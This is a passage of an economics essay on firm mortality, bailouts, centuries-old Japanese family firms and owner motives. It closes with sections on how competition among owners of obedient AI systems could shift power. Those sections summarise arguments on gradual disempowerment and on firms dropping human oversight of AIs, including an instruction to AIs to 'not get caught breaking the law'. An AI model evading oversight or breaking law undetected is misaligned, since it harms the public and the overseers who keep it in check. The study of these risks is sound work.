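Governments could not tell them apart quickly either, so they helped almost everyone. The United States lent about $800 billion to smaller businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to owners, lenders and suppliers. Albuquerque and Iyer consider the early, untargeted help essential, but think it may also have kept zombie firms in business.

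### Chip and AI companies

In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The terms were harsh in one respect, because Intel's shareholders gave up part of the company for money they had expected to get free.

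The deal could still soften Intel's budget constraint. According to Kornai, managers may expect help because of past rescues, because their organization is indispensable, or because they have good connections with whoever holds the money. Intel is the main American-owned maker of advanced processors, and the US government now loses money if Intel's shares fall.

Developers of AI models are easier to replace. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance its data centres, then withdrew the suggestion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want a guarantee. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and if one failed, others would take its place.

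The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model could not keep a promise of this kind. Such a promise is more believable when rivals can take over a failed company's customers and data centres, because refusing a bailout then does less damage. It would be less believable if several developers were in trouble at once, or if one of them owed so much that its failure threatened its lenders.

A guarantee also affects competition long before any firm fails. If it lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9% to 5%, the borrower saves $400 million a year. The borrower can spend that money on computers or lower prices, which gives it an advantage over an equally good rival without a guarantee.

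### Weaker selection, or selection for something else

The effect of rescues on selection depends on which firms get them. In the made-up industry where 8% of type A firms and 12% of type B firms exit each year, suppose 6% of each type leave for reasons unrelated to money, while another 2% of A firms and 6% of B firms run out of cash. Half of each type have political ties, and entrants copy the survivors in everything, including their ties.

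| Failing firms that get rescued | Exits in the first year | A's share after 10 years | A's share after 30 years | Share with ties after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 61% | 79% | 50% |
| Half, chosen at random | 8% | 55% | 66% | 50% |
| All those with political ties | 8% | 54% | 57% | 75% |
| All those of type A | 9% | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Random rescues weaken selection. When the rescuer saves its friends, type A's advantage almost disappears, but selection remains strong and now favours firms with ties to the rescuer. Both policies save the same number of firms in the first year, so the exit rate is not enough to tell them apart. If a rescuer could save only sound firms that were short of cash, as defenders of bailouts hope, type A would gain faster than with no rescues.

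Real rescuers fall between these cases. There is fairly good evidence from Japan that ties influence rescues, since weak borrowers there got more help from banks in their own business group. The evidence for size is mixed. China kept its large state firms, and governments rescued AIG and General Motors because their collapse would have hurt many others. Yet zombies tend to be smaller than other listed companies, and the American loans of 2020 went mainly to small businesses.

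In the IMF figures, zombies are less common among unlisted firms, which are usually smaller, than among listed ones. Albuquerque and Iyer think the most likely reason is that weak unlisted firms close sooner. Their data on unlisted firms come mostly from Europe and leave out many that do not publish accounts. If the pattern holds more widely, a struggling listed company gets several more years to recover than a similar unlisted one.

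## Very old family firms and owners who do not maximize profit

A firm can last for a very long time without being rescued, and without earning much, if it covers its costs and its owners want little more. The best-known examples are centuries-old family businesses, though a simple calculation suggests there should be almost none. Daepp and colleagues extrapolated from their hazard rate for listed companies, about 10% a year, and found that out of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last 100 years and none would last 200.

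Japan alone has ten times that many century-old firms. Teikoku Databank, a credit-research company, counted 45,284 in September 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *As Expected of the Land of Artisans*.

### The death rate that would produce so many old firms

Teikoku's main file holds about 1.5 million firms, according to Teikoku Databank's *山形県・「周年記念企業」調査（2026年）* (2026), so roughly 3% of them are at least a century old. If the same number of firms start every year and all face the same constant hazard $h$, the share older than 100 years is $e^{-100h}$. The count therefore requires

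$$e^{-100h} = \frac{45{,}284}{1{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.030, \qquad h \approx 3.5\%\ \text{a year}$$

Japan's 2021 economic census found about 3.4 million enterprises, and using that total raises the required hazard to 4.3%. If the number of new firms had grown by 1% a year, the required hazard would be one percentage point lower, because fewer firms would have started early enough to be old by now.

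These are ordinary rates for Japan, where official closure rates have been 3% to 4% in recent years. The projection from American data is so far off because differences in a yearly rate compound over a century. The table applies both rates to the 1.5 million firms.

| Age of firm | Expected at 10% a year | Expected at 3.5% a year | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 years | 68 | 45,300 | 45,284 |
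| Over 200 years | 0 | 1,370 | 1,813 |
| Over 300 years | 0 | 41 | 889 |
| Over 500 years | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Over 1,000 years | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The 3.5% rate fits the first row by construction and the second fairly closely, but it fits the later rows badly. Firms that have lasted two centuries must be at lower risk than the rest, as one would expect if weak firms die early. The real discrepancy is probably larger, since Japan had a much smaller economy in 1700 and presumably far fewer new firms.

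Exit records also suggest that very old firms have a low exit rate. starmark's *クールジャパン戦略における「老舗」の国内及び海外展開に向けた現状調査報告書* (2021), a survey of old firms for the government's Cool Japan programme, counted 33,398 century-old firms in 2019. It cites Teikoku's figure of 579 exits among such firms in that fiscal year, or about 1.7%. Of these exits, 105 were bankruptcies and 474 were closures or dissolutions without bankruptcy.

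Bankruptcies have increased since then. Teikoku recorded 112 among century-old firms in the first eight months of 2026 and expects more than 160 for the year, which would beat the record of 146 set in 2024 (潘, *日本企业破产数量创13年新高，百年老店加速倒下*, 2026). Sube Shoten, a tofu maker founded in 1877, stopped work in May because of thin margins and more expensive raw materials, and was preparing to file for bankruptcy (VnExpress, *Các công ty 100 tuổi của Nhật Bản biến mất*, 2026).

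Even 160 bankruptcies would be only about 0.35% of century-old firms. *Japan’s Corporate Bankruptcies Top 10,000 for Second Straight Year in 2025* reports 10,300 bankruptcies nationwide, or 0.3% of enterprises, although that figure comes from a different agency and leaves out bankruptcies with the smallest debts. Old firms therefore don't seem unusually likely to go bankrupt. There are also more old firms that could fail than there used to be, since 2,371 Japanese firms reach their hundredth year in 2026 alone, according to *From Textiles to Manga*.

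### Kongo Gumi

The oldest firm in Teikoku's count is Kongo Gumi, an Osaka builder of Buddhist temples. By its own account, it began in 578, when Prince Shotoku invited three craftsmen from the Korean kingdom of Baekje to build a temple. One of them, Kongo, stayed. The exact date is doubtful, because the prince would have been about four years old.

For centuries the temple, Shitenno-ji, paid the family a regular stipend. That ended after 1868, when a new government took away much of the temples' land. In the 1930s the head of the firm killed himself over its troubles, and his widow took charge and kept it going. Later the firm expanded into ordinary concrete buildings, where it competed with much larger contractors. It borrowed heavily during the property boom of the 1980s, and when land prices fell, it could not repay its debts.

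In January 2006 Takamatsu, a larger construction company, moved the temple business and most of the carpenters into a new subsidiary and gave it the Kongo Gumi name. The old company was renamed and went bankrupt that July. The family had lost the business, but the carpenters continued to build temples under Takamatsu's ownership.

Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi as a liquidation, while Teikoku still lists it as a surviving firm more than 1,400 years old. Both descriptions are defensible, since the craft continued after the legal entity ended. Rules for counting old firms are often generous. Kyoto's deputy governor told starmark that a firm can qualify for the prefecture's register even if an adopted heir or a senior clerk has taken over from the family, and he saw no need to be strict about firms changing trades.

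### Lists of old firms leave out the dead

The printing company DNP (2026) surveyed 314 century-old Japanese companies and attributed their longevity to continual adaptation. But the survey covered only survivors with annual sales of at least ¥10 billion. If 800 of 1,000 firms founded in 1926 had kept adapting, 200 had never changed, and 3% of each group had survived, 24 of the 30 survivors would be adapters. Surveying the survivors would show that 80% had adapted, even though adapting had no effect on survival.

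The starmark survey draws nearly the opposite lesson, attributing firms' long survival to their devotion to a single trade. But in its own figures, the most common business among century-old firms is renting out offices, with 873 firms, ahead of sake brewing with 785. Most of the office landlords started in another trade and later put up buildings on land they owned.

A firm's chance of surviving also depends on its location. About 5.4% of firms in Kyoto are at least a century old, compared with 0.17% in Okinawa. A ground battle in Okinawa killed a large part of the population in 1945, and the United States governed the islands until 1972, so the gap is weak evidence that Okinawan shopkeepers managed their businesses badly.

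International comparisons have a similar problem, because they depend on who kept records. A Bank of Korea study of 41 countries found that Japan had more than half of the known firms older than 200 years, as reported by the Taipei Times (2015). Japanese credit agencies record founding dates for more than a million firms, so some of Japan's lead may come from better records.

### How an owner can afford other aims

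An owner who only has to cover the firm's costs can spend the rest of the profit on other aims, such as keeping on an old employee or refusing to sell the family name. If a firm has assets $A$ that earn a return $r$, and debts $D$ at an interest rate $i$, the most it can give up each year without eating into its capital is

$$S = rA - iD$$

A firm with little debt can survive on lower profits because it owes less interest. In a report for Japan's economy ministry, Teikoku Databank found that equity financed 46% of the assets of listed mid-sized family firms on average, compared with 11% for other listed firms of that size. The table applies these shares to a firm with assets of ¥100 million and treats the rest as a loan at 3% interest.

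| | 46% equity | 11% equity |
|---|---|---|
| Interest each year | ¥1.6m | ¥2.7m |
| Left over if assets earn 5% | ¥3.4m | ¥2.3m |
| Left over if assets earn 2% | ¥0.4m | −¥0.7m |

In a poor year, the family firm can still pay its interest while the other firm loses money. The Teikoku report raises the possibility that family firms have so little debt because they are reluctant to borrow for expansion. If so, they are safer but grow more slowly, and Friedman would expect them to gradually lose market share to rivals that are more willing to borrow.

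Outside shareholders could object to that choice, but few very old firms have any. Japan for Sustainability's *Over 22,000 Japanese Companies Boast Histories of 100 Years or More* (2011) reports that only 347 of the 22,219 century-old firms in Teikoku's 2010 count (1.6%) were publicly listed. Nobody can buy an unlisted family firm without the family's consent, even if it is badly run.

Owning land helps a firm survive, but ordinary accounts don't show how, because they leave out the rent the owner gives up. Suppose a confectioner makes ¥4 million a year in a shop on her own plot, which she could rent out for ¥6 million. Her accounts show a profit, but she earns ¥2 million a year less than she would as a landlord. A rival with the same sales and other costs who had to pay that rent would lose ¥2 million a year and close. The office landlords in starmark's survey are owners who eventually chose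 to collect rent instead.

Many old firms also serve markets too small to attract a large competitor. Of the century-old firms whose staff numbers starmark could find, 57% have fewer than ten employees. The law has kept newcomers out of some trades. For decades, Japan has granted almost no new licences to brew sake for the home market, which must be part of the reason about 80% of its sake brewers are more than a century old.

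### Whether owners really accept lower returns

The best evidence that owners will accept more business risk to keep control comes from olive mills in southern Spain. Gómez-Mejía, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, studied 1,237 family-owned mills that could join a cooperative at any time over 54 years. Joining ended the family's control, and many families stayed independent even though this made poor results and failure much more likely.

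The families' choice to keep their mills independent is hard to explain by profit alone, unless they misjudged the risk, and it does not fit the usual picture of family firms as cautious. Gómez-Mejía and colleagues argue that families usually avoid risky business decisions but will take a large risk when the alternative is losing the firm. If so, selection should work against these families, because their preference for control makes their firms more likely to exit. Yet independent mills were still operating after half a century.

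American data are less clear. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found that private businesses earned no more on average than shares in listed companies. They should have earned much more, because owners typically had over 70% of their private business wealth in a single firm, and investors usually demand a higher return for such concentrated risk. Owners may have accepted lower returns for independence. They may also have been too optimistic about their businesses, or have liked the small chance of becoming very rich.

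The comparison depends on the period. Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, reproduced the result for 1989 to 1998, when share prices rose very fast, but found that private businesses earned higher returns than shares once she added later years. Part of the apparent sacrifice was therefore due to an unusually good decade for the stock market.

Surveys of owners give more direct evidence of their motives. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a survey of Americans who were starting a business. About half gave reasons other than money, such as being their own boss or choosing their hours. Roughly three-quarters wanted a business small enough to run themselves or with a few key employees. Some may have given these answers because their prospects were poor, but most were starting ordinary businesses in trades where small firms are normal,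 and few planned to offer anything new.

Such motives matter for selection because new firms do not inherit them from earlier ones. Founders who want independence enter every year, whether or not earlier founders like them did well. Even a high failure rate would not remove them from the population, just as type B firms never disappeared from the made-up industry when half the entrants were always type B.

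### The cost of choosing a relative

Handing the firm to a son or daughter is one of owners' most common aims besides profit. Firms with family successors often perform differently from others, but a simple comparison is misleading because a family may hire an outside manager only when the firm is in trouble, or only when it is doing well enough to attract a good one.

Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, avoided this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance and should not affect profits directly. In their data on more than 5,000 changes of chief executive in Denmark, a family successor was about ten percentage points more likely if the first child was a boy.

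Suppose that firms where the first child is a boy are 10 percentage points more likely to pass to a relative than firms where it is a girl, and that their profitability falls by 0.5 points more. If only the extra family successions can explain the gap in profitability, each one must lower profitability by 0.5/0.10, or 5 points. By this method, Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that choosing a relative lowered the yearly operating return on assets by at least four percentage points. The estimate applies to firms where the child's sex determines whether a relative takes over, and families with an obviously gifted heir may lose nothing.

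A loss of four points is large, but a firm that earned 10% on its assets would still earn 6%, which is enough to pay ordinary interest. Owners of a business with good margins can therefore keep choosing their children to run it for generations, while the same choice would quickly ruin a business that earned 3%. The loss was also greater in fast-growing industries and in those that employ highly skilled people, so family management should last longest in slow-growing industries that need less skill.

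Having no successor to choose can be worse. Asia Business Daily reports that 51% of century-old Japanese firms said they had no successor. *Record Number of Longstanding Japanese Companies Close Down in 2017* describes how some of them close while still making money. Younger firms also close while profitable. In Fukushima prefecture, 42% of the firms that closed or dissolved in 2025 had made a profit in their last financial year, and 55% owned more than they owed, according to Teikoku Databank's *福島県・「休廃業・解散」動向調査（2025年）* (2026). These exits depend on the owner's age and the children's plans, so they would not make the surviving firms more efficient.

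A Japanese business family without a capable son can adopt a promising manager as its heir, who often marries a daughter and takes the family name. Osamu Suzuki, who ran the carmaker Suzuki for decades, was born Osamu Matsuda and joined the founding family this way.

*Adoptive Expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) compared listed Japanese companies over several decades after the Second World War. Firms run by adopted heirs did better than those run by blood heirs, and about as well as those still run by their founders. Firms run by either kind of heir did better than manager-run firms without a controlling family. The possibility of adoption may also make a son work harder, because he knows his father can replace him.

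Good firms may find it easier to attract talented adoptees. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by using facts about the family, such as the sex of its children, much as the Danish study did, and still found that adoption improved performance. But they studied only listed firms. A small firm, such as a tofu maker with five employees, has less to offer an ambitious young manager, so adoption probably works less well for the families that most need it.

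### Danish foundations

Some owners avoid the problem of heirs by leaving the firm to a foundation, which usually has no right to sell it. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundations' charters typically require them to preserve the company and to give some of its profits to science or charity.

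The economist Steen Thomsen, with Poulsen and other colleagues, found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that listed companies with foundation owners performed no worse than others, which counts against the view that firms need profit-seeking owners to stay efficient.

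A company can survive longer than others without being better managed. A foundation with a majority of the votes can refuse every takeover bid, and takeovers accounted for 45% of exits in the American data. If ordinary companies exit at 10% a year and takeovers cause 45% of those exits, equally well-run companies that nobody can buy would exit at 5.5% a year. After forty years, 10% of them would still exist, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary companies.

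Founders also tend to create foundations late in life, after the company has succeeded. Carlsberg was already a famous brewery when its founder, J.C. Jacobsen, left it to his foundation in 1887. Researchers can compare foundation-owned companies with others of the same age and size, but companies with equally good prospects are harder to find.

### Survival and share of the economy

Firms whose owners do not maximize profit could survive indefinitely while becoming less and less important to the economy. Most sake brewers, for example, are very old firms, but sake shipments in Japan have fallen by more than three-quarters since the early 1970s.

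The number of old firms is a poor measure of their economic importance, because a few very large ones employ so many of the workers. In starmark's figures, 65 century-old organizations have at least 5,000 employees each, or at least 325,000 in total, while the 16,749 with fewer than ten employees have at most about 151,000 in total. The largest include railways, insurers and drug makers, and many of them have outside shareholders like other large companies.

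How much of the economy such owners keep depends mostly on how fast firms grow. In the made-up industry with exit rates of 8% and 12% and evenly split entrants, type B settles at 40% of firms. Suppose type A owners maximize profit, type B owners want independence, and all firms start at the same size. If type B firms never grow while type A firms grow by 4% a year relative to the size of a new firm, type B firms will eventually produce about 26% of output. If type A firms grow by 8%, type B firms will eventually produce only 5% of output, though they will still make up 40% of firms.

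The American record looks more like the second case, because the largest 0.1% of corporations have almost doubled their share of corporate assets since the early 1930s. Founders keep starting small owner-run firms, which remain very numerous but hold a much smaller share of business wealth than they used to.

Large companies can also have owners with aims other than maximizing profit. A foundation held most of the votes in Novo Nordisk when it became Europe's most valuable listed company in 2023 on sales of its diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The foundation was an active owner. In 2025, after the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the chairman and several directors left in a dispute with the foundation over how much to change the board.

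## What firm turnover implies for competition among owners of obedient AI systems

Intent alignment would settle whether AI systems obey the people and organizations they act for, but not which of those owners come out ahead. One argument holds that competition could change who has power even if no AI ever disobeyed:

1. Every AI system does what its owner wants.
2. Owners want different things. Some hand decisions to AIs freely while others insist on checking them, some reinvest their income while others spend it, and some refuse profitable business that they consider harmful.
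3. Some of these choices make an owner's share of resources grow.
4. Owners stick to their choices, or others copy the successful ones.
5. Resources therefore pass to owners with particular habits, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. In the historical example of farming, farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease.

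The record of firm mortality and turnover is evidence about steps 3 and 4. Applying it to owners of AI is an inference, because past firms never differed in how much they relied on machines that could do almost any job.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight of their AIs to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive, because AI labour needs no rest, can be copied with only computing power, and may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, likewise expects rivals to outcompete companies and countries that resist delegating to AIs. He adds that less responsible companies will loosen their AIs' instructions,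 for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". An obedient AI would follow either instruction, so this part of his argument also applies to competition among owners of obedient AIs.

The weak point is the link between delegating and losing power. An obedient AI that runs a whole company still runs it for the owner, who could delegate as much as any rival and keep her own aims. Competition might then make everyone delegate without favouring any particular aims, except where the aims themselves cost money, as when an owner spends her profits on a museum or refuses to sell an addictive product. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that an owner who no longer understands what her company does has little real control over it. That is a serious worry, but it is about how much control obedience gives an owner in practice, and it would apply even if competition did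 not select among owners.

### Selection among AIs and selection among their owners

Hendrycks focuses mainly on selection among the AIs themselves. AIs vary, some spread more than others, and new ones resemble old ones, which is all that natural selection requires. He expects the AIs that spread most to be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still produce docile creatures. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated and expect its traits to depend on what its breeders want. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of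 descent and leaves less for natural selection to explain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes AI as selected for pleasing its users, and describes AIs that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs as a greater danger than AIs that want to dominate.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could select its AIs for lethality. Their reply to Hendrycks is therefore compatible with the argument about owners. If AI traits follow their breeders' wishes, it matters a great deal which breeders competition favours.

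The debate resumed in 2026, after Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on the threat from "evolvable AI". They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts the cutting-edge methods in their paper as domestication and thinks they overstate how close a dangerous regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) first invoke the precautionary principle, which can justify acting on an uncertain threat but isn't evidence that the threat is near. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. If all AIs obey their owners,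 every case is a breeder case, so this dispute is mostly about whether obedience would last.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how quickly competition can change a population of AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model. In each round, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

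Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined it 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they ignored mistakes and charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) it wrote. They removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In a neutral version without money, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

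The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents removed per round | 0.74 (4%) | 1.99 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

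Turnover was nearly the same in the token market and the neutral version, yet accuracy ended at 10% in one and 67% in the other. In the token market, the average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100 in the last round, and bankruptcies continued. The market that fined errors had the lowest turnover but a very large change in accuracy. An agent there broke even at 80% accuracy, so few went bankrupt once most agents exceeded that. A low exit rate can therefore mean that selection has already removed most of the agents that could not break even.

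The rise in the neutral version was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may tend to write longer and more careful prompts whatever the market rewards. If so, about half of the 57-point gain in the market that fined errors would have happened without selection. The collapse in the token market is more convincing evidence of selection because it went against that tendency.

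Accuracy had no price in the token market, and it fell. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. By the end, some prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". No agent schemed, since none knew the payment rule or received any feedback. Owners might similarly lose the habit of checking their AIs if competition rewarded speed and nobody paid for checking, though Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this analogy.

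If a round were a year, 4% to 10% turnover would be ordinary for firms. But traits spread much faster among the agents than among firms, for two reasons. Only the prompt gave an agent a lasting advantage, whereas a firm can fail because of its location or the price of oil. And every newcomer was a close copy of a top earner. In the made-up industry with exit rates of 8% and 12%, type A reached 61% in ten years when entrants matched the survivors' mix of types. If every entrant copied a type A firm because those firms earned more, A would reach 86%. It would reach 83% even if both types exited at 10%.

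Real founders are much less selective. Most of the carmakers and law firms in the spin-off studies had no identified parent firm, and founders seldom know which of a firm's habits made it successful. The experiment shows that turnover like that of firms can transform a population in 25 rounds when copying is this good, but not that competition among companies would do the same.

### Pressure that changes firms without replacing them

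Competition can also change what every firm does without any firm closing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of identical firms that choose what share of their tasks to automate. A firm saves an amount $s$ on each automated task, but the worker it lays off has less to spend, which costs the industry $\ell$ in sales. With $N$ firms, only $\ell/N$ of that loss falls on the firm that made the decision. If $k$ measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate, then

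$$\text{each firm's choice} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \text{best for all the firms} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income. This makes $s$ 70% of a wage and $\ell$ 35%. If $k$ equals one wage, a monopolist automates 35% of its tasks, each of two rivals automates 52.5%, and each of seven automates 65%. The share approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. The firms know they would all make more profit if they all stopped at 35%, but each does better by automating more, whatever the others do.

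The covariance term in Price's equation is zero here because the firms are identical, so all of the change is adaptation and would not appear in turnover statistics. If one owner stopped at 35% while her six rivals went to 65%, her costs would exceed theirs by about 6% of her original wage bill. She could stay in business if her margin were wide enough, much like the family owners who accept lower returns to keep control.

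The size of the effect depends heavily on how much workers spend on what their own industry makes. In most single industries, that is far less than half their income. If they spent 5%, firms in a crowded industry would automate 70% of tasks, slightly more than the 66.5% that would be best for them. The argument is stronger for a whole economy, where almost any firm's laid-off workers are some other firm's customers. The effect would reverse if laid-off workers found better-paid jobs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers who lost jobs in the past usually suffered lasting losses of income.

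The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would conclude the same within a year. Executives may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. But if Dorsey was right, a very large change in how companies use AI could happen within surviving firms.

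Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical study from Google DeepMind, describe conditions under which AI would replace firms instead. They separate an AI's competence at tasks from its coordination, meaning how well it works with others. In their main example, the most productive size for a firm is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

where $y$ is the average coordination of its members. At 0.75, the level of most people in the example, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no limit, and in a large enough market a single giant AI firm takes over.

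In one simulation, Imas and colleagues hold coordination steady and make the AIs gradually more competent. As they do, a firm that employs both people and AIs gradually reduces its human specialists from about 4.6 to none. In another, they hold competence steady and improve coordination. The number of human specialists stays at twelve until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and the human-only firms all disappear at once.

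If the second simulation is realistic, decades of stable exit rates would give no warning of the change. Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts. So far they see leaner start-ups and flatter hierarchies, but no big effects on employment or market structure. They think current AIs still coordinate poorly, and cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

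### How fast resources could change hands

Hendrycks argues that selection among AIs could be extremely fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. But owners do not turn over faster just because their software does. For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was poor at mathematics. Imas and colleagues report that by 2026 developers were running thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. If listed companies have a half-life of ten years, about two-thirds of those listed in 2020 would still have been listed in 2026 and could have used the new systems.

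This makes it hard for exits to select among ways of using AI. Suppose that close human checking lowers a company's yearly chance of survival by four percentage points with one generation of AI, and that the next generation arrives in two years. In an evenly split industry, companies that check less would gain about two percentage points of market share by then. They would lose that gain if the new AIs made expensive mistakes when unsupervised. Assadi similarly argues that, for institutions in general, technology has recently changed too fast for selection to finish favouring the practices that suited any one stage. Habits that help a company under almost any technology, such as reinvesting, would have more time to spread.

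Even a steady advantage changes an industry slowly through exits. Among American makers of gasoline, concrete and other simple goods, much more efficient plants gained less than 1% a year on the others through closures. If owners who delegate more to AI systems gained 1% a year on the rest, they would take about 440 years to go from 10% to 90% of an industry. They would take 46 years at 10% a year and about 17 years at 30%.

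A quick shift would therefore have to come from growth, and productive firms have not grown much faster than others in the past. This may be partly because hiring and training are slow and expensive. AI could change that, since a company that runs on AI can double its workforce by renting more computers. But this prediction is an inference from the technology, and a lack of customers may limit growth more than hiring does, because renting computers does not bring in orders.

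Faster growth would also magnify differences in what owners do with their money. Suppose two owners start equally rich and earn the same return, but one reinvests everything while the other spends half his income on causes he values.

| Yearly return for both | Spender's share after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% | 20% |
| 30% | 23% | 2.5% |

Neither owner fails, and both AIs do exactly what they are told. This is the strongest case for selection among owners, because it doesn't depend on differences in skill or on exits. But it does depend on both owners keeping their habits for decades, and returns of 30% would be very unlikely to last that long.

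### What obedient AI could do to inheritance

Selection among firms accumulates slowly because new firms resemble old ones so little. Yudkowsky attributed this lack of resemblance to how much firms depend on a few executives who cannot be copied. AI could remove that obstacle. Assadi points out that an AI need not age or die, and that people could copy it like other software and reset it if its goals drifted. An owner could open a new branch with the same AI managers, and a founder's aims could outlast the founder.

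In the earlier calculation, new firms could get nine times as far ahead if they kept 90% of their parents' lead instead of 50%. Such faithful copying would make selection among firms much more like selection among organisms.

Faithful copying would also help owners whose aims are not competitive. A family that wants to keep a small brewery going for its own sake could leave it to an AI that wants the same thing, and would no longer need a willing heir. Because faithful copying preserves whatever aims an owner has, its effect depends on whether rivals can take the owner's resources.

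Hendrycks expects companies with less capable AI designs to copy more capable ones, and many companies may rent the same few models. Rivals would then differ less in competence, and selection can only act on differences. The remaining differences would be in what owners asked their AIs to do, so owners' aims might account for more of the gap between winners and losers than they do now.

### Which owners could hold out

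An owner with no debts and no outside shareholders can accept low returns for a very long time, and obedient AI alone would not change that. State support may also protect some AI companies. Such owners would still lose share to rivals who grew faster. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the table above, the spender who earns 30% is four times as rich after ten years, but his share has fallen by more than half.

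They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the AIs are obedient, they would be bidding on behalf of other owners. Suppose electricity makes up a fifth of a bakery's costs and demand from data centres raises the price of electricity by half. The bakery's costs would rise by 10%, turning an 8% margin into a loss unless it could raise its prices. Having no debt would not prevent this loss.

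Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage large enough for local authorities to ignore their rivals. A company's protection from takeover is a small-scale example of the third, but it depends on a state that enforces property rights and can resist pressure from other states.

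Coordination is difficult even when everyone would gain. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a voluntary agreement to automate less fails because each firm profits by breaking it. Free entry does not solve the problem, but a tax on automation does. With seven firms and the earlier figures, a tax of 30% of a wage on each automated task would cut the share of automated tasks from 65% to 35%. But a government can tax only firms under its authority. Foreign rivals that paid no such tax would have lower costs, and the government would face much the same choice as an owner who wants to hold back.
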